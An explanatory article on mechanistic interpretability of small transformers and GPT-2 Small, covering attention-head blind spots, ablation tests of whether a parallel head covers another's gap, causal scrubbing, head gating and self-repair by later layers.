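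The fourth row contains the adversarial-looking inputs. Many of the strings that head 2.1 missed ended in an opening bracket, a clear horizon failure because nothing follows to close it. Most of these strings were largely closing brackets. Head 2.0 rejects them because they have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the full model should too.

### How the signal fades

The cause is two layers earlier, in head 0.0. Its attention is not confined to the current position and those after it. Some of the weight leaks to earlier positions, where it is spread fairly evenly. If b is the total weight that leaks from position q, the head in effect computes an adjusted share:

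```
adjusted(q) = b × prefix + (1 − b) × suffix
```

Here "prefix" is the share of opening brackets before q, and "suffix" is the share from q to the end, which is p(q). The researchers estimated b for each position and string length from the attention patterns. At an opening bracket, these patterns hardly depend on the other brackets, so the same values apply to every string of a given length.

Take the 16-bracket string `())))())))())))(`. Three of the first 15 brackets are opening ones, so the prefix share at the last position is 3/15 = 0.2, and the suffix share is 1. With an illustrative b of 0.7, the adjusted share is

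```
0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.14 + 0.30 = 0.44
```

This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the position passes. Without the leak, head 0.0 would have written its full vector there, since 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. With the leak, it writes −0.12 times that vector, which is weak and has the wrong sign. This string fails the horizon test only at the last position, so head 2.1 has no other failure to detect.

The size of the error depends on the rest of the string. The table keeps b at 0.7 and varies the number of opening brackets among the first 15. The last bracket is always an opening one, so every string should fail the horizon test.

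| Opening brackets in first 15 | Adjusted share at the end | Adjusted horizon test there | Count test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | passes | fails |
| 3 | 0.44 | passes | fails |
| 4 | 0.49 | passes | fails |
| 5 | 0.53 | fails | fails |
| 7 | 0.63 | fails | passes |

More closing brackets early in the string make the failure harder for head 2.1 to detect, but they also make the counts more unequal, which helps head 2.0. Only the string with seven opening brackets passes the count test, and the adjusted horizon test still works on that string.

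Both heads depend on head 0.0, but the leak affects only head 2.1. The count test uses head 0.0's output at position 1, where attention has no earlier brackets to leak to.

Head 2.1 has a blind spot here if we count every position that violates the horizon test, since it is meant to detect such positions and fails to respond to one. But no change to its own attention would be enough to fix this, because the information never reached that position in usable form. Head 0.0 is the one that under-attends, since at the last position it gives the final bracket 0.3 of its attention weight when it should give it all.

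### Why the leak cannot hide a failure when the counts are equal

The pattern in the table holds for every string length and every position. Whenever a string passes the count test, the adjusted horizon test gives the same result as the true one. The proof relies only on head 0.0 giving each position in the suffix more weight than each position in the prefix. For a string of n brackets, this means b is less than (q − 1)/n, the fraction of the string that lies before q.

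If the string passes the count test, its overall share of opening brackets is 0.5. That share is also a weighted average of the prefix and suffix shares:

```
0.5 = (q − 1)/n × prefix + (1 − (q − 1)/n) × suffix
```

Subtracting this from the formula for the adjusted share gives

```
adjusted(q) − 0.5 = ((q − 1)/n − b) × (suffix − prefix)
```

The first factor is positive, so the adjusted share exceeds 0.5 exactly when the suffix share exceeds the prefix share. The two shares average to 0.5, so the suffix share is larger exactly when it is above 0.5, which is when the true horizon test fails. At position 1 there is no prefix, b is zero, and the two tests are identical.

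So the leak can hide a horizon failure only in a string whose counts are unequal, and head 2.0's job is to reject those strings. This is a stronger result than finding that head 2.0 was right on a sample, but it rests on an idealised model in which head 0.0 spreads its weight evenly within the prefix and within the suffix, and the later components compare the result with 0.5 exactly. The plot of contributions is consistent with the result but doesn't test whether the model would fail on these strings without head 2.0.

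The formula also suggests that the real model might fail on strings with equal counts whose suffix share is only slightly above the prefix share, because the margin is very small. One example is 40 brackets made of a balanced group of 18, then `)(`, then a balanced group of 20. The only horizon failure is at position 20, where the suffix share is 11/21, or 0.524, and the prefix share is 9/19, or 0.474. If b is 0.3, the adjusted share is 0.509. The string still fails the exact test, as it should, but an MLP that approximates the threshold could easily get this wrong.

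Head 2.0's tests would not help, because the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. Another head may cover the gap, since the researchers had early evidence that head 1.1 detects some horizon failures and passes them to head 2.0. They also report that the model struggles on strings chosen because they had fooled other models, but they left those strings out of their analysis, so we don't know which head fails on them.

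### How much of the model the explanation accounts for

Redwood tested its account with causal scrubbing, which replaces a model's internal values with values from other inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. If head 2.1 responds only to whether a string passes the horizon test, its outputs on any two failing strings should be interchangeable. The researchers made many such swaps at random and reported the percentage of loss recovered, where 100% matches the unaltered model and 0% matches a model whose outputs they shuffled between inputs.

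| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% |
| Same, with the first-bracket check added to 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.30 | 93% |
| Same, and 2.1 reads only the horizon result at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| Same, with the adjusted share | 0.68 | 84% |
| Same, with details of how 1.0 and 2.0 get the count result | 1.22 | 72% |
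| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% |

The drop from 93% to 77% comes from a much stricter test, which drew the input to head 2.1 at each position from a different string. One swap could therefore bring in as many as 40 unrelated inputs. Head 2.1 rejects a string if it finds a failure anywhere, so a single misleading input is enough to change the verdict.

Using the adjusted share raised the recovered loss from 77% to 84%. This supports the formula for the leak, but most of the gain came from positions that head 2.1 wrongly flags, not from strings that it misses. For example, if the prefix share is 0.8, the suffix share 0.4 and b is 0.5, the true test passes, but the adjusted share is 0.6, so head 2.1 treats the position as a failure. The original hypothesis allowed the researchers to put such a position into a balanced string, which the adjusted version does not allow. In the original string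 the false alarm is harmless, because a real horizon failure always occurs earlier.

The percentages also make the results look better than the losses do. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that gave every string that probability of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model's loss is higher than this at both 77% and 84%. A researcher on the project defended the scores by saying that the original model is extremely confident, so a few wrong swaps increase the loss greatly.

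A high score can also hide an incomplete hypothesis. The first version of the account recovered 88% without the first-bracket check. The plot of the two heads' contributions had already revealed the omission, but the score did not. Some more detailed hypotheses scored higher for what the researchers considered bad reasons. Drawing parts of one position's input from different strings had diluted the stray signals that would otherwise have exposed the error.

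### Repeated letters: a failure that nothing corrects

Weights can also reveal failures unrelated to missing attention. One researcher trained small attention-only transformers, with four heads per layer, on 24-letter sequences, each made of four copies of a random six-letter block. A perfect model would predict every letter after the first block.

One of the models had a single layer with "smeared" keys, in which each key also carries information about the preceding token. This lets one layer do what normally takes an induction head and an earlier supporting head. The researcher worked out the model's algorithm from its weights and attention patterns. Two heads copy the letter five places back, which is the letter that comes next. The other two attend to the last few letters and lower their scores. The direct path from the current letter's embedding to the logits lowers the current letter's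 score. This path's copying score, the measure used above for B5H0, is close to −1.

Suppressing the current letter is sensible for this data, because the next letter in a random block is the same only one time in 26, but it is wrong for blocks such as AABBCC. On sequences of this kind, the smeared-key model's loss rose from 1.24 to 2.31, and a two-layer model's rose from 1.40 to 2.31.

These increases are larger than they look, because no model can predict the letters of the first block. If the loss averages all 23 predictions in a sequence, five of them are guesses among 26 letters, so the minimum average loss is about 0.71. The smeared-key model's loss above that minimum tripled, from 0.53 to 1.60.

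The high loss comes from the direct path and the two heads that do not copy, not from a blind spot. After the first A in a later block, the letter five places back is the second A of the previous block, so the copying heads are designed to attend to the right place. The direct path and the other two heads then lower the score of A. In the bracket checker, by contrast, head 2.0's signal favors the right answer when head 2.1's does not. High loss alone is therefore not enough to establish a gap in attention.

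Blocks made of three doubled letters are also rare, occurring once in every 26³ (17,576) random blocks on average. The model trained on about 2.6 million sequences, so it would have seen roughly 146 of them. As with large jumps in sorting, these cases contributed too little to the training loss for training to push the model much toward handling them.

The researcher also found inputs that separate the smeared-key model from the two-layer one. Their test losses were fairly close, but they appeared to search the text differently. The smeared-key model mostly used the most recent copy of the next letter, while the two-layer model seemed to look for the first copy. To test this, the researcher gave both models two different blocks, such as XYZRST followed by ABCDEF, and measured the loss on 12 more letters that repeated either the first block or the second.

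| Last 12 letters repeat | Smeared-key model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| The first block | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| The second block | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The results matched the predicted preferences, although the smeared-key model's preference was slight. A loss of 6.42 means the two-layer model typically gave the correct letter a probability of about 0.2%. An input that exposes a gap in one model may therefore be easy for another model with a similar score on ordinary inputs.

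## Testing whether a parallel head covers the gap

When a model answers correctly despite a gap in head A, another head in the same layer, B, is the easiest component to test as the source of the missing information.

Heads in the same layer cannot affect each other, so removing A leaves B's attention weights and output unchanged. If B covers the gap, the two heads must have learned that division during training.

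Training can fit B to A's gaps even though the heads never communicate. Each update depends on the whole model's error, so B's weights barely change on inputs that A already handles, but move towards supplying the answer on inputs that A gets wrong. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of this process, in which the heads learn features one after another if the features differ in strength. The pattern of weights across the heads for a new feature tends to grow at right angles to the patterns for features already learned. However, individual heads do not each settle on one feature, so the theory gives no reason to expect a tidy division between them.

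### Sorting inputs and removing heads

The test has three steps:

1. Define A's gap from its average attention or its weights, using one set of inputs, and then take fresh inputs for the test.
2. Sort the fresh inputs by whether the position A needs falls in the gap. Use the labels for this, not the model's answers, because sorting by the answers would build the result into the groups.
3. Run each group four times, with neither head removed, A removed, B removed and both removed, and record the accuracy and the loss.

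It also helps to record the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of its strongest rival.

In this invented example of coverage, a model without heads A and B has no preference between two answers. Outside the gap, A adds 4 to the margin and B adds nothing. Inside the gap, A attends to the wrong position and subtracts 1, while B adds 4.

| Removed | Margin in gap | Accuracy in gap | Loss in gap | Margin outside | Accuracy outside | Loss outside |
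|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 100% | 0.05 | 4 | 100% | 0.02 |
| A | 4 | 100% | 0.02 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| B | −1 | 0% | 1.31 | 4 | 100% | 0.02 |
| Both | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

Removing B hurts the model's performance only inside the gap, and removing A hurts it only outside. Inside the gap, the model does better with both heads removed than with only B removed, because A's contribution there is harmful.

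The pattern disappears if the analyst does not sort the inputs by whether they fall in the gap. If a fifth of them do, overall accuracy is 100% with both heads, 60% without A, 80% without B and 50% without either. Two heads that each help a bit on every input could produce the same figures, so the analyst can't tell from them that each head is useless on the other's inputs.

Other results inside the gap have other explanations. If the model is wrong with both heads present, nothing covers the gap, as with large jumps in the sorting model. If the model is right and removing B changes nothing, something else covers the gap, possibly a later layer or A's own OV circuit, as with three close numbers in sorting. If performance drops only when both heads are removed, A can supply the answer by itself on those inputs, and its low attention was misleading.

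Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call that last pattern an OR gate. In an AND gate, removing either head does as much damage as removing both. In an ADDER gate, removing each head does its own separate damage. They prove that the usual method of disabling components in an otherwise normal run cannot find every member of an OR gate, but restoring components in a disabled run can. The four-way test includes a version of this second method, because comparing "both removed" with "A removed" shows what B contributes without A.

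### Why the margin is the best measure

Each head adds a fixed amount to the margin in the example, so B's effect should not depend on whether A is present. We can check this by subtracting one effect from the other:

```
growth in B's effect = [margin without A − margin without both]
                       − [margin with both − margin without B]
                     = [4 − 0] − [3 − (−1)] = 0
```

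However, removing B raises the loss by 1.26 when A is present and by 0.67 when A is absent, although B writes the same thing in both cases. These increases differ because loss is a curved function of the margin.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranks components by a similar difference, computed from all the model's logits. A component scores zero if it contributes the same amount with and without the others, however important it is. A head that covers a parallel head's gap should therefore score about zero, while a backup that comes into use only after a removal should score well above zero. Two parallel heads must score exactly zero in a one-layer model with no MLP or normalisation. In a deeper model, their score can differ from zero only because of something after the layer, such as self-repair.

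### Checks on the second head

The four-way test shows that the model needs B inside the gap. Three further checks help to show why.

The first check is whether B attends to the positions that A misses. The analyst measures B's average attention to those positions on inputs in the gap, then blocks only that attention. If this does as much damage as removing B, B's help comes from those positions. If it does little damage, B helps in some other way. Head 2.0 of the bracket checker, for example, helps by detecting unequal bracket counts, which lets it reject strings that head 2.1 misses.

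The second check is whether B's output favours the right answer, so its direct contribution to the margin should be positive inside the gap. A head that attends to the right position but writes nothing useful from it would fail.

The last check is whether the damage from removing B disappears outside the gap. If the damage is similar everywhere, B probably supplies something the whole model needs, and the damage inside the gap is weak evidence that B covers it.

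*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows why ablation tests need controls such as random heads and an unrelated task. Huang used half of the examples to pick the five heads in GPT-2 Small whose removal most hurt a simple copying task, then tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. But the same heads also mattered on an unrelated arithmetic task. The difference between their effects on copying and arithmetic was not clearly larger than it was for random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun gave even weaker evidence (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where removing a head can disrupt almost any later computation.

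A suitable control for coverage is to repeat the test with each head in the layer other than A and B in B's place, which means ten heads in GPT-2 Small. If several of them do as much damage as B, the analyst has not found a specific partner for A.

### Removing the right thing

Huang also found an easily made mistake in existing ablation code. An attention layer usually concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own matrix and adding the results. To remove a head, the code must zero that head's section before the multiplication. Afterward, every section contains a mixture of all the heads, so zeroing one removes part of every head's contribution.

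The wrong version runs without errors and gives plausible numbers. On the copying task, the effects it assigned to GPT-2 Small's 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. A simple safeguard is to compare the residual stream just after the layer with and without the removal. The difference should equal the removed head's output.

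Accuracy can miss a real effect. GPT-2 Small was right on 99.5% of the copying examples and 0.0% of the arithmetic ones, so accuracy could not fall on arithmetic and could miss a loss of confidence on copying. In the invented example, removing A inside the gap raises the margin from 3 to 4, which shows that A was doing harm, but accuracy stays at 100%.

### Zero, mean or resample

The choice of ablation can change the result of the test. In the invented example, suppose that the two answers are equally common and that B adds 4 to whichever answer it reads. Here is what happens inside the gap, with A left in place, when we replace B's output in three ways:

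| Replacement for B's output | Margin | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | 0% | 1.31 |
| Average over many inputs | −1 | 0% | 1.31 |
| Output on another random input | 3 or −5 | 50% | 2.53 |

B's average contribution is zero here because B pushes towards each answer equally often. With resampling, the other input has the same right answer half of the time, so B's contribution is still correct in those cases and pushes towards the wrong answer in the rest. Resampling therefore lowers accuracy less than zero ablation does, but raises loss more.

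Zero ablation also removes any constant part of a head's output, which mean ablation keeps. Only the part that varies between inputs matters for a coverage test, because it carries the information that A missed. Mean ablation is therefore a sensible default when the inputs are tightly controlled, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) recommends it for such cases. On more varied tasks, however, the practical versions of mean ablation tested in the paper often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads.

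The inputs used to compute the average should also include plenty from outside the gap. If an analyst averages B's output only over inputs in the gap, the average will contain whatever those outputs have in common. Suppose the gap consists of one letter and B's output signals that letter. B's average output over inputs that contain the letter would be the same signal, so replacing B's output with that average would remove nothing.

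The choice between zeros and averages does not always matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.1-8B that knocked out the five heads most important for a set of school maths problems. The score dropped by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with averages, a difference smaller than the variation between random samples of the problems. Knocking out five random heads lowered the score by about 6%. Li and Janson found much larger differences between methods in GPT-2 Small, so it is safer to run at least two methods and rely on the conclusions they share.

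### Causal Head Gating

The four-way test can miss coverage when more than one head does the covering. Suppose a third head, C, also adds 4 to the margin inside the gap. Removing only B or only C then leaves a margin of 3, and the model is still right, so neither head seems necessary when tested one at a time against A. Testing every combination of heads would reveal the shared coverage, but a layer of 12 heads has 4,096 combinations.

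Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid this by fitting all the heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, freeze the model's weights, and adjust the gates to minimise

```
−(log-probability of the correct text) − λ × Σ σ⁻¹(gate)
```

where σ⁻¹ is a function that increases with the gate, clipped so that it does not overwhelm the first term. They first fit the gates with λ = 0. From that starting point they fit them twice more, once with a positive λ, which pushes every gate towards 1, and once with a negative λ, which pushes every gate towards 0. A head that affects the task resists one of the pushes.

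| Role | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | little change |

An analyst could test coverage by fitting the gates separately on inputs inside and outside the gap. In the example with only A and B, A should be interfering inside the gap and facilitating outside it, and B should be facilitating inside and irrelevant outside. With C added, the fit that pushes gates towards 0 must keep B or C at least partly open, because the margin is negative when both are closed. Which one it keeps may vary between runs, so the analyst should repeat the fit from several random starts.

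Repeating the fit matters because the results can vary widely between random seeds. Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten seeds. On syntax problems, 68% to 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in every run. Mathematics was more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating in every run. They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, with little overlap, that are each sufficient for a task. In such models, there may therefore be more than one answer to which head covers a gap.

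Gating shows which heads matter on a task, but not what they compute. It also can't distinguish a parallel head that was already supplying the information from a later head that supplies it only in response to the gating, because later layers can adjust to the gates.

### Two heads with opposite preferences

In a toy model built to study how heads share work, the heads cover each other's gaps almost by design. The model has one layer with two heads and no MLP. Each input contains two "signal" tokens drawn from 1, 2, 3 and 4, possibly the same, scattered among irrelevant tokens and followed by a 0. At the 0, the model must output a label for the pair, whatever its order. It gets all ten possible pairs right.

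Each head ranks tokens in a strict order and puts nearly all of its weight on the highest-ranked token present. Head 0's order is 2, 3, 4, 1, and head 1's is the opposite, 1, 4, 3, 2, so the heads attend to different tokens whenever the two signals differ. If the signals are 3 and 4, head 0 attends to the 3 and ignores the 4, and head 1 does the reverse.

Where a head attends also carries information about the tokens it doesn't attend to. When head 0 attends to 4, the input can't contain 2 or 3, because the head would have attended to them instead, so the other signal must be 1 or 4. The head can therefore raise the logits of just the pairs of 4 with 1 or 4, as the heads in the trained model roughly do.

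| Token attended to | Pairs still possible given head 0 | Pairs still possible given head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-1 | 1-1, 1-2, 1-3, 1-4 |
| 2 | 2-2, 1-2, 2-3, 2-4 | 2-2 |
| 3 | 3-3, 1-3, 3-4 | 3-3, 2-3 |
| 4 | 4-4, 1-4 | 4-4, 2-4, 3-4 |

For any input, the correct pair is the only one that appears in both heads' lists. When the input is 3 and 4, head 0 leaves 3-3, 1-3 and 3-4 as possible pairs, and head 1 leaves 4-4, 2-4 and 3-4. Only 3-4 is in both lists.

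A simple coverage test would give misleading results on this model for two reasons. First, a token such as 4 is in head 0's gap only when a 2 or 3 is present, so sorting inputs by token type is not enough. Second, head 1 is needed even where head 0 has missed nothing. If both signals are 2, both heads attend to a 2, but head 0 alone would leave four pairs possible. Removing head 1 would therefore hurt performance outside the gap too. If each head raised all the pairs it left possible equally, either head alone would be right on 40% of inputs, assuming all ten pairs were equally common.

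The model's author presented it as an example of superposition across heads, meaning that the task needs more patterns than the model has heads. A commenter objected that one head is enough if its query and key vectors have at least four dimensions (the trained heads had five). That head would attend equally to all the signal tokens, and each token would add to the logits of the pairs that contain it, with slightly more going to the pair that contains it twice. If each token adds 2 to an ordinary pair and 3 to a double, the signals 1 and 2 give 4 to 1-2, 3 to 1-1 and 2-2, and 2 or less to every other pair. Two 1s give 6 to 1-1 and at most 4 to any other pair. The commenter saw the opposite preferences as a way for two limited heads to split one computation so that their errors cancel.

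The author agreed, having found the same one-head solution on paper before training anything, and accepted that they had used the word "superposition" loosely. But they pointed out that two heads with only one dimension each could still solve the task, even though the simple solution is not available at that size. Two larger heads also tended to learn the opposite orders rather than the simple solution.

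The objection is right about what the task requires. It does not affect whether the heads cover each other, but it shows that the gaps were not necessary for the task. Training produced them anyway, as it did in the sorting model.

### The first letter that occurs only once

An earlier puzzle in the same monthly series as the sorting model has a split between three heads. At each position in a string of letters, the model must name the first letter that has occurred exactly once so far. For "abacb" the answers are a, a, b, b, c. The model has two layers of three heads and no MLP, and it is about 99% accurate.

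Some heads in the first layer attend from a repeated letter to its earlier copy. Heads in the second layer use this to find repeated letters and lower their logits. Other routes through the same heads raise the logits of early letters that differ from the current one, which are more likely to be the answer.

The second-layer heads divide the ten letters between them without overlap:

| Head | Letters |
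|---|---|
| 1.0 | a, c |
| 1.1 | d, e, f, j |
| 1.2 | b, g, h, i |

The evidence for the split comes from tables of how each path through the model changes the logits. A coverage test would remove head 1.0 and check whether the model makes errors only on strings where a or c is the right answer or a plausible wrong one.

The split involves effects on the logits as well as attention. The route through heads 0.2 and 1.0 lowers the logit of a when a has occurred twice, but raises the logit of c when c has occurred early. The route for c is hard to see in the attention patterns because many positions attend weakly to the early c, and head 1.0 then attends weakly to all of those positions. An analyst who looked only for strong attention to c could conclude that no head handles it.

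### Counting distinct letters

A more recent puzzle offers the best evidence of coverage, because its analysis includes ablation. In Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), a model reads ten tokens drawn from the letters a to j and must output how many different letters there are. The model has two layers of four heads, 9,600 parameters, and no MLP, normalisation or position information. One solution, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, finds that the second layer's heads split the alphabet into four groups:

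| Letters | Second-layer head | How the head counts them |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | attends to b if present, otherwise to the start token |
| f | 1 | attends to f if present, otherwise to g, d or h |
| a, d, g, h | 2 | attends to a late position, where the first layer has recorded which of the four have occurred |
| c, e, i, j | 3 | attends less to the start token for each of the four that is present |

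Mean-ablating any one of these heads reduced accuracy to 0% when the input contained one of that head's letters and left it at 100% otherwise. The predicted count fell by roughly the number of those letters in the input. So each head is needed to count its own letters but not any others.

To produce this result, the replacement must have acted like the head's output when its letters are absent. The choice of reference inputs matters here too, because an average over a balanced mixture of inputs would lie between "absent" and "present" and could cause errors in both groups.

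Grouping the inputs by the letters they contain is essential in this model. Among uniformly random sequences, 35% contain no b, so removing head 0 would leave accuracy at about 35%. Only 0.6% contain none of a, d, g and h, so removing head 2 would leave accuracy near zero. Overall accuracy would therefore make head 2 seem far more important, even though the two heads are equally necessary for their own letters.

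Heads 1 and 2 pass all three checks for coverage of f. Head 2 gives f zero attention. Head 1, in the same layer, attends to f whenever f is present, and head 1's output then raises the count by exactly one. Removing head 1 hurts performance only when f is present. As with the sorting heads, whether f is a blind spot of head 2 depends on how the analyst describes head 2's function.

The letter b is different, because all four heads of the *first* layer ignore it. Their scores for b as a key are strongly negative, so no other letter attends to it in that layer, and no parallel head covers the gap. The gap does no harm because a head in the next layer attends to b directly. Staying unmixed with other letters also makes b easier to recognise there.

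Head 3 counts the letters c, e, i and j without needing to attend to them, so the attention check can fail even when a head does handle the letters. Each first-layer head writes one of the four letters into the answer position, where the second layer's queries come from. Each write weakens head 3's match with the start token, whose score falls from 19.2 with none of the letters to 3.6 with all of them. Attending to the start token favours low counts, so weaker attention to it leads to a higher count.

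### Two induction heads in GPT-2 Small

Language models have many heads that seem to do the same job, and induction heads are the standard example. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* examined the features associated with each head and found that those of 5.1 mostly concerned long matches, where at least two tokens in a row match earlier text, as when "ABC … AB" leads to C. The features of 5.5 mostly concerned matches of a single token.

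Two tests that did not use the autoencoders gave consistent results. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the expected position rose from below 0.3 for single-token matches to above 0.7 for longer ones, while head 5.5's was already about 0.7 for single-token matches. The researchers then replaced the second-to-last matching token in real examples of long matches with a random one, leaving only one matching token. Head 5.1's attention to the expected position fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at 0.43.

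So head 5.1 has a gap for single-token matches, and head 5.5 attends to the positions that head 5.1 misses. This satisfies the first check for coverage but not the others, because the experiment measured attention and not how removing each head changes the prediction. It is also debatable whether head 5.1 should attend after a single-token match, which is weaker evidence about the next token than a long match. To complete the test, an analyst would group inputs by match length, remove head 5.1, head 5.5 and both in separate runs, and measure the log-probability of the token that followed the earlier copy.

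The two heads are unlikely to account for the whole ability, since GPT-2 Small has further induction heads in layer 6. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that mean-ablating the five heads with the strongest induction attention in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of what the models gain from seeing a repeated passage. In Pythia-2.8B, the gain nearly vanished (a 97.1% loss) only after 443 of the model's 1,024 heads were removed. Removing 443 heads chosen at random from the remaining ones reduced the gain by 2.9%.

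*HydraHead* (2026) finds that the 16 heads in a middle-to-late layer of Qwen3-1.7B favour many different next tokens, and that some heads are critical for long texts while others in the same layer are easy to replace. Such differences make it possible for one head to cover another's gap, but different outputs alone don't show that it does.

A pair of heads may also be the wrong unit to test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* finds that most components of a model's query and key weights extend across every head in a layer, and that none belongs to a single head. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* shows in small transformers that training can spread one computation over several heads, whose separate attention patterns look meaningless even though their sum is precise. In such a layer, a gap in one head means little, so it makes sense to first ablate the whole layer's attention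 and check whether the information passes through it.

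## Ruling out repair by later layers

When a head's output is missing, components in later layers may change what they write in a way that reduces the damage to the answer, even if no parallel head covers the gap. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can distort the four-way removal test. If later layers make up for the loss of head A, A looks less important than it is. If they make up for the loss of head B, an analyst may wrongly conclude that B does not cover A's gap.

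### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare what removing a head does to a logit with what it would do if nothing else in the model changed:

```
self-repair = observed change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution
```

Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer. If the other components' outputs stayed the same, removing A would lower the logit by 2.0. If the logit falls by only 1.2, the self-repair is −1.2 − (−2.0) = 0.8. This table breaks the invented example down by component.

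| Component | Contribution with A | Contribution without A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Head B, same layer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Head C, later layer | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Head D, later layer | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Everything else | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Logit | 4.0 | 2.8 | −1.2 |

A self-repair of zero is not evidence against coverage. Head B is in the same layer as A, so it writes the same output with or without A and adds nothing to the self-repair. In the earlier example, A subtracted 1 from the margin inside the gap and B added 4. Removing A raises the margin by 1, as A's direct contribution predicts, so the self-repair is zero even though the model is right only because of B.

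The measure can also be negative. If removing a helpful head does more damage than losing its direct contribution alone would, later components were using its output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. Repair and breakage can cancel, so a total near zero does not prove that later layers stayed the same.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report self-repair. It examines how GPT-2 Small supplies the missing name in the John-and-Mary sentences described earlier. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, and the average difference was 3.56. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 do the last step by attending to "Mary" and copying it.

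Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with averages over sentences that contained three unrelated names. Other heads, which do not normally move the right name to the output, then began to do so. They called these other heads backup name movers.

The word "backup" may exaggerate how special these heads are. Rushing and Nanda found that, on more varied text, these heads sometimes move names in the intact model too. The heads also move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same signal that a name needs copying, and that the earlier heads cancel this signal once they have copied the name. They offer this as one case of a broader, speculative idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer adjusts a running guess to improve it.

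They also informally observed that induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to be repaired, which is evidence against the idea. The induction-head ablations in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* do not necessarily contradict this. Removing the five strongest heads reduced the gain from a repeated passage by only 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. These figures measure how much of the ability survives, not whether anything changed to preserve it, and other induction heads could already have been supplying the same answer before the ablation.

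### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then recalculated how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original top answer.

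"The Hydra Effect" gives examples in which ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLPs had been lowering the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

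This experiment removes a whole attention layer, so other heads in that layer cannot explain the recovery. It does not test how the model would respond to losing a single head.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation, because DeepMind trained their model without dropout. They found it odd that a model would be robust to a kind of damage it never encounters in use. They conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor models that can work without it.

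### Suppression that weakens

Repair can occur even when no other component finds the missing information. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit, and a later component that reads the head's output cancels 70% of this, subtracting 1.4. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0, and the difference of 1.4 counts as self-repair.

*Copy Suppression* documents repair by later layers in GPT-2 Small. Heads L10H7 and L11H10 attend to a word that earlier components are predicting and lower its logit. Ablating the name movers made these two heads suppress the correct name less. They accounted for 39% of the repair, calculated by dividing each later component's change by the total change.

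The backup heads responded in the opposite way, although both responses raise the right name's logit:

| Later head | Attention to the name once the name movers are gone | What attending to the name does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | falls | lowers its logit | less is subtracted |
| Backup head | rises | raises its logit | more is added |

The suppressing heads respond partly to how strongly the residual stream already predicts the name. Removing that part of the signal made little difference to most of the backup heads, so those backup heads must respond to something else that the name movers write, which the paper does not identify.

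Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is a steady opposition that weakens when the signal it opposes weakens. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied their activations between the value on a true statement and the value on its false counterpart. A dose of +1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. For most later components, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

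```
contribution = own + γ × dose
```

If γ is negative, the component works against the signal, but less so as the signal weakens. In a made-up example with a γ of −0.4 and an "own" term of 0.1, the component contributes −0.3 at full dose, −0.1 at half dose and +0.1 at zero.

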